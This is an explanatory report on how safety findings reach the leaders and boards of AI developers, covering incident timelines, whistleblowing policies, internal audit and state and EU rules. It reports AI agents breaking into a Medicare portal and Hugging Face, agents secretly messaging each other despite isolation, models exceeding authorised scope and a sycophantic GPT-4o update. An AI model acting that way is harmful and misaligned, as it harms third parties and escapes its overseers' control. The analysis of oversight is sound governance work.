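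The Trust receives each Risk Report when the board does, and its approval is also needed when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from rivals' systems. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion may arrive 37 days after the board gets it. By then, customers could have been using the tester's agent for a month. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would make the reviews much more useful for a launch decision.

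The Trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, so it might hear of a problem sooner in conversation. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees could ask which findings the drafters left out without being AI researchers, but they would need expert advice to judge the answer. The Nimrod case shows the danger of a safety document reaching someone who cannot assess it.

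Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The filing disclosed that the board has a safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because Narasimhan also runs Novartis, he probably depends on Anthropic's executives for much of what he knows about its models.

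The founders also hold a combined 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees support them. If he is right, the Trust is weakest when both the founders and the staff want to launch.

Staff can also check what the board receives. A tester who reads a Risk Report may notice that it omits the password incident. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says that as the company grows, some information has become too sensitive to share so widely. That is a reasonable security concern, but fewer people can now notice an omission from the full report.

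The Trust has at least one regular opportunity to comment publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with a commentary from the Trust. The trustees could use it to tell the public that the company had ignored them, though a yearly commentary can't stop a launch.

### How does a finding move through OpenAI?

At OpenAI, a tester's finding would go to the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that advises the company's leaders. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the board can reverse the leaders' decision.

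OpenAI's board follows this work through its Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

In principle, this gives OpenAI's board a better chance to intervene before a launch than Anthropic's board, because Anthropic's executives normally inform the board after they decide. But the power to delay a launch is useful only if the briefing includes the reasons for delay. If OpenAI's leaders report that the agent passed its test in 38 of 40 runs, the committee may never learn what happened in the other two. One remedy would be to send the committee the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and any objections in the group's own words.

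The Safety Advisory Group also can't assess a problem that nobody sends it. For example, the tester's team lead could treat the password incident as a software bug and patch it without reporting it.

Staff can also report problems through other channels, such as hotlines. OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline by June 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October. AIWI counts OpenAI as the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and notes that it did so after scandals that year. A hotline would help the tester only if the person who answers it can recognise a dangerous finding and reach someone with power over the launch. A compliance lawyer who is good at investigating harassment or fraud may not know whether two bad runs in forty are serious.

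### Why did OpenAI put safety under a research leader?

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

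Mark Chen said the reason was to give safety staff an earlier role in launch decisions, according to Jackson Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Engadget, 2026). *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the memo also described faster training, shorter release cycles and problems coordinating safety work.

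The argument has some force. Suppose a proper safety review takes three weeks. If a company releases a model every 12 weeks, reviewers can start after most of the training is finished and still have nine weeks to spare. If it releases one every four weeks, they have only one, and any serious finding will threaten the release date. Reviewers who work with the researchers from the start could ask for a safer design before anyone has promised a launch. The doubts about Starliner would likewise have been most useful before its launch.

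The objection is that safety staff lose independence when their manager is also responsible for research. Glaese now has to weigh a safety team's request for a delay against a research team's wish to finish, and she may decide before anyone above her hears about it. She also presumably influences the pay and promotion of the safety staff who ask for the delay. By contrast, NASA and Boeing separated engineers' reporting lines from the managers responsible for delivery after their accidents.

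These two goals conflict less than people in the debate suggest. NASA's technical authorities work alongside a programme but report to someone else, so a company can involve safety staff early without putting them under the head of research. OpenAI's reason therefore explains why safety staff should be involved early, but it doesn't fully explain why Glaese should manage them. The best defence of the new structure is probably that staff with the same manager share information more readily and find it harder to ignore each other.

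How much independence the safety teams have lost depends on what Jain can do without Glaese's agreement. If Jain can take a finding to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee herself, the teams can still report problems directly, though doing so could damage her relationship with her manager. If she needs Glaese's permission, the decision to report belongs to someone who is responsible for delivering research.

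Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The earlier change evidently did not fix coordination, since Mark Chen still saw problems with it in 2026. The company may have gradually stopped following the earlier arrangement, or the arrangement may not have worked. OpenAI could check the latest version by recording how many weeks before each launch the safety teams first raised a concern, and how often leaders changed the launch because of it. Earlier warnings would support the company's reason for the change, unless leaders also overruled them more often.

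### Does OpenAI still have a preparedness team?

The preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work between existing teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, the head of safety.

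The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and Constantin later acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating it. The two accounts both describe senior people who are each responsible for one kind of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ on whether the people doing this work still form a team.

That could make a difference to the tester's finding. The cybersecurity lead might see that an agent used a password once in every 20 runs and consider the risk manageable. The self-improvement lead might think the same about researchers' plans to let that agent train other models. Neither would necessarily realize that an agent that sometimes opened forbidden servers was about to get access to the company's most important ones. Constantin wrote that no single team now has the whole picture, but OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

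One person can combine three reports, but she also has to run the rest of the safety organisation. A shared team would have more chances to notice a connection, for instance when two members discuss the same agent over lunch. Meetings between the leads could have a similar effect. The important question for the Safety Advisory Group is whether anyone has the job of looking for risks that fall between the three subjects, which OpenAI did not address in its statement.

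Three safety employees dismissed from OpenAI addressed an open letter to the board committee in October. Dismissed employees no longer have access to most of the company's internal reporting routes, so the letter does not prove that those routes had failed.

### What have the other developers published?

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have described their arrangements in less detail. In February 2025 Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review its plans when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. The same month, Microsoft gave the decision on such models to executive officers or their delegates, and said that staff could report concerns anonymously through its ordinary channels. Meta left the decision to a leadership team. In August 2025, xAI described assigning an owner to each major risk.

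Outsiders can learn roughly who decides from these documents, but much less about how a frontline worker's warning would reach those people. AIWI reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. Microsoft was not among the six companies it compared. A company may have good private rules that its staff know well, but outsiders can't check them, and people deciding where to work can't compare them.

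In a large company, a warning about one AI agent has to compete with many other products for the board's attention, and it may pass through several more managers on the way. Alphabet's board oversees a search engine, a cloud business and self-driving cars as well as Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's board has an equally wide range of products to consider. However, such companies usually have internal auditors and lawyers who are used to dealing with directors, which a young AI developer might lack.

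### How do outsiders score these arrangements?

AIWI grades companies on how open they are about internal reporting. A company reaches Level 1 if it publishes its whistleblowing policy. For Level 2, it must also publish data on how people use the reporting system and what happens afterwards.

| Developer | Level 1: policy published by December 2025 | Level 2: regular data on use and outcomes |
|---|---|---|
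| OpenAI | Yes, in October 2024 | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of one policy | No |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI | No, or only fragments | No |

Two of the six companies had therefore reached Level 1, and none had reached Level 2, though Anthropic came closest. AIWI calls it the first leading AI developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system. AIWI also says Anthropic informally shared some information about use of the channel during a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AIWI thinks Anthropic would be the first AI company anywhere to reach Level 2 if it published such information regularly.

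AIWI stresses that these grades measure openness, not quality. It planned to evaluate the content of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies separately, using a framework from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. That evaluation would still cover only what the companies have written, not what they do. A company could publish an excellent policy and quietly give poor reviews to people who use it, or publish nothing and have a chief executive who reads every test log. On Ajax, the written system for passing risks upwards was slower than the informal routes.

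Outsiders would learn more from Level 2 data. AIWI suggests companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. Suppose two developers each receive 30 reports a year, but 27 are anonymous at the first and 6 at the second. Staff at the second probably trust their company more, although the first may have made its anonymous form easier to find.

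AIWI's suggestions do not include how long a report takes to reach someone who can stop a launch. Adding this would be valuable because a warning that arrives after 60 days would count as a success in most of the other figures. A company could publish the typical delay without revealing what any report was about.

### Can an AI agent raise a concern?

An AI agent may be the first to encounter a problem, for instance when another agent sends it a stolen password. Anthropic's process for reporting breaches is open to its staff, which does not include AI agents. But some models working inside the company had direct mechanisms for escalating concerns, according to Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic did not explain in that document who reads them or how many reach an executive.

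Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development activities and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. Such a system might notice the tester's agent opening a server at three in the morning, when no human was looking. The policy doesn't specify who would receive the alert. That person would need the kind of triage described earlier for automated alerts, because agents can produce far more messages than people.

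Reports from agents are also harder to interpret than reports from staff. An agent might raise false alarms because its training rewarded caution, or stay silent because its training rewarded finishing the task. If the agent and the system watching it are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same problem. The company could check for missed problems by planting faults, much like the test alerts suggested earlier, and counting how many the agents report.

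## What reached the leaders of AI developers in recent safety incidents, and when?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The company did not find the break-in until August and did not tell Australia until September. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard about it is still unknown.

Four dates show where delays occurred in a case like this: when the event happened, when someone first detected it, when senior leaders learned of it, and when the people affected heard. A long delay before detection suggests weak monitoring, while a long delay between detection and leaders learning of it suggests weak reporting. The leaders are responsible for any delay after that. Outsiders often know only when the event happened and when the company disclosed it, so they can't tell which of these problems the company has.

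### From the Medicare portal to the Prime Minister

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a public body. It then got into an online portal with statistics on health spending and retrieved data that was not public. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

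Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament on 23 November. With dates from other news reports added, the sequence in Australian time was:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs |
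| 1 September | Altman meets Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | The agency's head of cybersecurity tells other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability" |
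| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public after speaking to Altman |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

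The news took 92 days to get from the portal to the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to send the email. The remaining nine days passed within the Australian government.

OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner, because the agent tried and failed to get into the other health body before it got into Medicare. An alarm for failed attempts to reach private data might have alerted someone before the breach. OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching old runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Australia's own monitoring also missed the breach. At the October hearing, OpenAI agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email.

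That email accurately disclosed that a model had read internal files, and it offered a briefing. But it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public. A busy analyst could easily have taken it for another software bug report rather than a foreign company's disclosure that its agent had broken into a government system. Albanese complained about the form of the notice as well as the delay.

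Services Australia then made a milder version of the same mistake. Its staff spent several days confirming the weakness, and the warning to technology executives mentioned only a potential weakness. The Prime Minister's office could have heard on 11 September that OpenAI had reported an unconfirmed break-in.

### Did Altman know when he met the deputy prime minister?

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, met Marles, a senior minister, in person nine days before OpenAI sent the email, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by Guardian Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach at least 20 days before the meeting, but that does not establish that Altman knew about it.

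If nobody had told Altman, the report had stopped or slowed somewhere between the security team and him, and a direct reporting line might have helped. If he did know, he chose not to mention it or did not think it important enough, and OpenAI would need a rule about what its leaders must disclose.

OpenAI's legal team helped draft the email, so people outside the security staff knew about the breach by 10 September. The lawyers' involvement doesn't show that an executive had read the draft, although lawyers often advise executives. Altman knew by 24 September at the latest, when Albanese announced that the two had spoken. OpenAI could narrow the range of possible dates by publishing when it first sent any executive a message about the breach.

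### Why OpenAI waited

The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* that neither company would appear at the 1 October hearing. Both appeared in Sydney on 6 October before a committee of members from both houses of Parliament. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

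Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said the company had not gone to ministers because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical people. He called both the response and this reasoning not good enough.

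In August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia that one of its agents had got into the portal, that it did not yet know how much the agent had read, and that it would write again in three days. The agency could then have closed the portal about a month earlier. During that month, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. It is reasonable to want more facts before contacting an agency, since reporting every odd log entry would raise false alarms and a wrong first account is hard to correct. But OpenAI already knew which website was involved, and Services Australia was better placed to find out what the agent had touched.

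OpenAI's new rule resembles the Ajax review's advice on escalating doubts. Kwon said the company will now notify those affected even if it does not fully understand what happened, update them regularly, and make sure several parts of a government know. He added that monitors now watch models in real time during tests and raise an alarm if a model uses the internet in ways it should not.

OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, in the week before the hearing. That was far quicker than the Medicare notice, but it is a single case, and it came while Australian politicians and journalists were watching the company closely. The typical delay over the next year would be better evidence. The rule, as Kwon described it, is also about notifying people outside OpenAI, so a company could follow it even if its chief executive first heard of each breach from outsiders.

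OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for old breaches, and Pearlman reports that the review goes back to November 2025. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. A security analyst cannot authorise a search on that scale, so leaders have to decide to look before there is much to report.

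### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Hugging Face therefore detected the attack at least four days before OpenAI realized its agents were involved. The date the news reached OpenAI's senior leaders is unknown.

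METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so there should have been none. Counting the messages would have shown that something was wrong, without anyone having to read them.

Two OpenAI employees wrote to executives about weak monitoring months before the break-ins. If the press account is right, the executives put the schedule first, and the break-ins went unseen partly because the safeguard was still missing. An incident can therefore go unseen even after leaders have been warned about the gap in monitoring, though better monitoring might not have caught these particular agents.

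Relying on victims to notice such problems is slow. Suppose each organisation that an agent breaks into has an independent 2% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one has noticed is only 18% after ten break-ins (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 87% after 100. A developer that depends on complaints would usually hear of the problem only after dozens of break-ins.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches dated back to April, and the company discovered them in July, up to three months later. KBC reported that Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. As at OpenAI, the company already had the evidence in its files, and an incident elsewhere prompted staff to read them.

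Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He added that it would have told the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The dates when Anthropic told the three organisations it did breach would be a better test of that promise, but they are unknown, as is the date when its chief executive or board learned of the breaches.

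A search that finds nothing may also have missed something. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters. Unless that incident happened after the July review, the review missed it. Orr's statement is still useful evidence, because a company knows more once it has read its transcripts, but the statement can't rule out a breach that the reviewers didn't recognise.

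### Two warnings that decision-makers heard

In the cases described so far, the first sign was in a log, but people raised the doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good, and OpenAI decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. Altman acknowledged the fault publicly on 27 April, and the company began to withdraw the update the next day.

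The testers' doubts reached whoever made the decision, who gave more weight to evidence that looked better. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to approve releases, so its good results did not show that the testers were wrong. A decision-maker who asked what the tests had measured would have seen that the two kinds of evidence did not conflict. The testers would have been more persuasive with an example, such as a bad business idea that the old model criticised and the new one praised. OpenAI said afterwards that it would be willing to block a launch because of testers' impressions, even when the figures looked good.

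The other warning concerned a user. On 10 February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

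OpenAI said the account had not met its standard for telling the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. If a company flags 1,000 users a year for violent conversations and one of them is planning an attack, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who are not, including some who were writing fiction or describing their fears. A high standard protects those people but also makes the company likely not to report the user who is planning an attack. OpenAI later changed its rules and said it would have referred the account under the new ones.

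This failure differed from the Medicare breach. The developer's system detected the conversations, its staff recognised the danger, and the question reached people there with authority. Public sources do not establish which leaders made the decision, or whether Altman or the board took part. A faster reporting line would have changed little, because the disagreement was about the standard.

### The disputed record of the Deployment Safety Board

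An older dispute shows how hard it can be to establish who knew what. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Both points are now established, because Microsoft conceded them against its own interest.

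The evidence of what OpenAI's leaders told their directors comes from personal accounts. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that the independent directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. By the same account, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, found that it had approved only one.

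If those accounts are accurate, the chief executive did not pass the news to the board, which learned it through an informal direct line instead. But the former directors had dismissed Altman and had reason to defend that decision. The new board's chairman, Bret Taylor, said an outside law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. That finding is about the directors' motives, so it doesn't settle whether Altman gave them wrong information. The safety board's dated approval records could show how many of the additions it had approved.

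### When leaders stopped a release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The fault resembles that of the invented tester's agent, which left its task in two of forty runs. In this case, the finding reached someone who could act on it before customers had the model.

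OpenAI also paused an internal model built for long-horizon tasks, which take an agent many hours or days. No customer was waiting for the model, so the company presumably lost more in researchers' time than in sales.

Recent events, rather than good reporting lines alone, may explain these decisions. By late September OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, apologised to Australia and started a costly search for other victims. A warning that an agent exceeded its authority would have worried any executive that month. In April, leaders might have given the same warning the answer about keeping to schedule. Separating the effect of the reporting lines from that of recent events would require knowing how OpenAI's leaders respond to such findings after a quiet year.

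### Where did each report fail?

The public dates are patchiest for what happened inside the companies:

| Case | Event | First detection | Senior leaders knew | Those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026, US time | By 12 August | Unknown, but Altman by 24 September | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | Unknown | Hugging Face found the attack itself |
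| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | July | Unknown | Unknown, but public on 30 July |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Before release | Decision-makers knew before release, names unknown | 27 April |
| Tumbler Ridge | 10 February 2026 | June 2025, when systems flagged the account | Reportedly during the 2025 debate, names unknown | Police heard after the attack |
| Microsoft's test in India | Late 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
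| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October 2026 | During internal tests, date unknown | By 28 September, when the press reported the decision | No public release to warn about |

No employee knew about the breaches by agents until somebody read the logs, so a direct line to the chief executive would have gone unused before then. OpenAI then softened its report of the Medicare breach by describing a break-in as a vulnerability, and sent it to an inbox for routine tips. Word of the breach may also not have reached Altman for a time. The missing approval in India is the clearest candidate for a report that was stopped on its way up, but only if the former directors' accounts are right.

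Leaders, or people acting for them, heard and overruled the GPT-4o and Tumbler Ridge warnings and the employees' letter about monitoring. A company with this problem gains little from asking staff to speak up more, since they already did. It could instead require whoever overrules a warning to write down the reason and what new evidence would change the decision. For GPT-4o, that evidence might have been the result of a sycophancy test, which someone could then have run before the launch.

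Seven cases can't show which failure is most common, because problems that stay hidden, or that leaders fix early, rarely reach the public record.

### Who wrote the record?

Many of these dates come from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote the account of the GPT-4o release and the technical report on Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced its own breaches. Both had reason to be frank because a false account could be exposed later, and OpenAI published an embarrassing admission about its testers. But each company still chose which dates to include. Press reports based on unnamed employees partly offset this, although those employees may have lost an argument and want the public to know that they were right.

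In the Medicare timeline, outside access lets readers examine nine days of delay in Canberra much more closely than 83 days at OpenAI. After a senator asked for the documents, the public could see to the minute when Services Australia opened the email. For OpenAI, the timeline has only one entry between the breach in June and the email in September, and it gives only a date by which the company's security team had written the incident down.

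Testimony to Parliament has limits too. An opposition politician asked Kwon whether staff had used AI to write the notice to Services Australia. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported days later that the legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text. The detail did no harm, but Kwon had flown from the United States to answer questions about this one incident and still did not know whether his company had used AI to write the five-paragraph email.

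## Who can check what a developer tells its leaders about its own systems?

If a board hears about a model only from the executives who want to release it, the board has nothing to compare their account with. It could get a second account from internal auditors, outside evaluators who work in the company's offices, or auditors the company hires to satisfy a law. A few outside evaluators had started work by December 2026, but the first audits required by an American state will not begin until 2028.

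### What would internal auditors look for?

Schuett argues that AI developers need internal auditors because some weak tests and safeguards will go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them. Auditors could ask how the company chose which dangers to test for. They could try to predict later test results from early ones, which would help executives judge how far to trust the tests. They could also sit in on meetings where staff interpret a worrying result, and check whether the company follows its own safety policy. A pause costs so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are good enough.

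An auditor could also measure how often the main findings of test reports reach the chief executive, a figure most boards don't have. Suppose the auditor picks 20 reports from the past six months and finds that the main finding reached the chief executive in 14 cases. The board would learn that roughly three in ten findings were not getting through, and could ask where they were being lost. With a sample of only 20, the figure would be a rough estimate.

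Schuett accepts that auditors slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He considers such a delay worthwhile. A team lead with a launch date may disagree, and may respond as defensively as the IT teams who thought their auditors were unfair.

Executives can also capture an audit team by gaining informal influence over people who are meant to be independent of them. Capture could leave a board worse off than if it had no auditors, because the directors would believe somebody was checking. Auditors can also miss the fault. Few people understand both auditing and AI, and there is no established method for auditing a developer of the most advanced models. Schuett suggests hiring some people from each field and training them in the other.

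Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, although well-run companies may just be more willing to pay for it. According to Schuett, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team in 2024, though Schuett acknowledged that some might have one without saying so. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing makes it more likely to have one, since internal audit is standard at listed companies, but these teams have traditionally focused on finance.

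### Four choices in setting up an audit team

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the practical decisions:

| Choice | Options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, the systems around it, or the decisions about it | Findings about a model go out of date fastest, while findings about decisions may miss technical faults |
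| Access | Policies, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical data such as logs and model weights | The most revealing evidence is also the most dangerous to leak |
| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or a mixture | Employees look less independent, and an outside firm needs the company's secrets |
| Frequency | Yearly, more often, after an incident, or continuously by software | Frequent audits take time from the safety staff they are meant to help |

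An audit's scope determines which part of the tester's problem it would find. Auditors of the model would repeat the forty runs. Auditors of the systems around it would open a forbidden server and check whether an alarm sounded. Auditors of decisions would trace who received the tester's write-up. The last kind of audit is the cheapest but can give false comfort. In 2017, Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written policies for handling security incidents, but attackers exploited known weaknesses it had left unpatched.

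Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether the reporting route is well designed, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether anyone uses it. Gomez and colleagues suggest protecting the most sensitive material with secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

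They favour a mixed staffing arrangement, in which an employee is in charge and brings in outside specialists. The employee can see evidence too sensitive to share outside the company, and the specialists bring skills and credibility. The arrangement can also change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from an outside provider to a mixed team and then to a mostly internal one between 2018 and 2024.

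Yearly audits are normal for high-risk work in other fields, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major AI releases, so a company would release about three models between audits. Even the rapid review an auditor starts after an incident takes six to eight weeks. Internal auditors therefore can't settle whether the tester's agent should launch next Monday. They can tell the board whether the company usually handles such findings properly, which matters more for later launches.

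Software could check some controls continuously, for instance by flagging any failed test that nobody has responded to within three days, but someone would then have to check the software. All these recommendations come from auditing standards and reasoning about trade-offs, because the researchers had no audit team at an AI developer whose results they could measure.

### What does the law require inside a company?

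Four sets of rules affect how reports move within AI developers:

| Rules | Companies covered | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | For the main duties, developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Expected of signatories since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
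| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers as SB 53 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same large developers as SB 53 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

SB 53 requires the companies it covers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel to staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). These staff can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response.

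The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires the company to share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The sharing requirement addresses a weakness in Anthropic's policy, which doesn't guarantee that a director will see a report about the chief executive.

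These deadlines are too late for a launch a week away. A company could meet them even if it sent the tester a first update three weeks after the launch and told the directors two months after that. The directors also have no deadline for replying. Two bad runs may not meet the threshold of a specific and substantial danger. The tester would have a better argument if the agent had evaded its developer's control, which is one of the risks that SB 53 covers.

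The tester could also report that the company had broken its own safety framework. SB 53 makes the commitments in that framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). OpenAI was spending that much every two days to search its old logs for break-ins, so the fine alone would do little to deter a large developer. Making the commitments binding also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

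The EU code approaches the problem by dividing up the work. A company that signs it must assign four duties:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages severe risks, typically through a board committee.
- Ownership means managing those risks, and belongs to executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and watching how well they do it.
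- Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the whole process is adequate.

A company can satisfy this part of the code by, among other steps, giving the support and monitoring duty to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, would not fit that description. OpenAI may have given the duty to someone else or argue that another division of work suits it. Gomez and colleagues note that companies can choose who provides assurance, as long as the results reach the board or an equivalent body.

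Kodama and Chen add that signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. Paying a safety manager a bonus for launching on time would be hard to reconcile with the incentive requirement. For most new models, signatories must also use outside evaluators, with a recommended minimum of 20 working days of access before release. To meet that minimum, a company that releases a model every four weeks would have to give evaluators access to the next model the day after each launch. Meta declined to sign the code and has to show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law.

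The RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 but is stricter about what developers must tell the state. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and must publish more detailed frameworks. The shorter deadline could also speed up internal reporting, because a team lead can't hold a finding for a week if the company must notify the state within 72 hours.

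### What will Illinois's auditors check?

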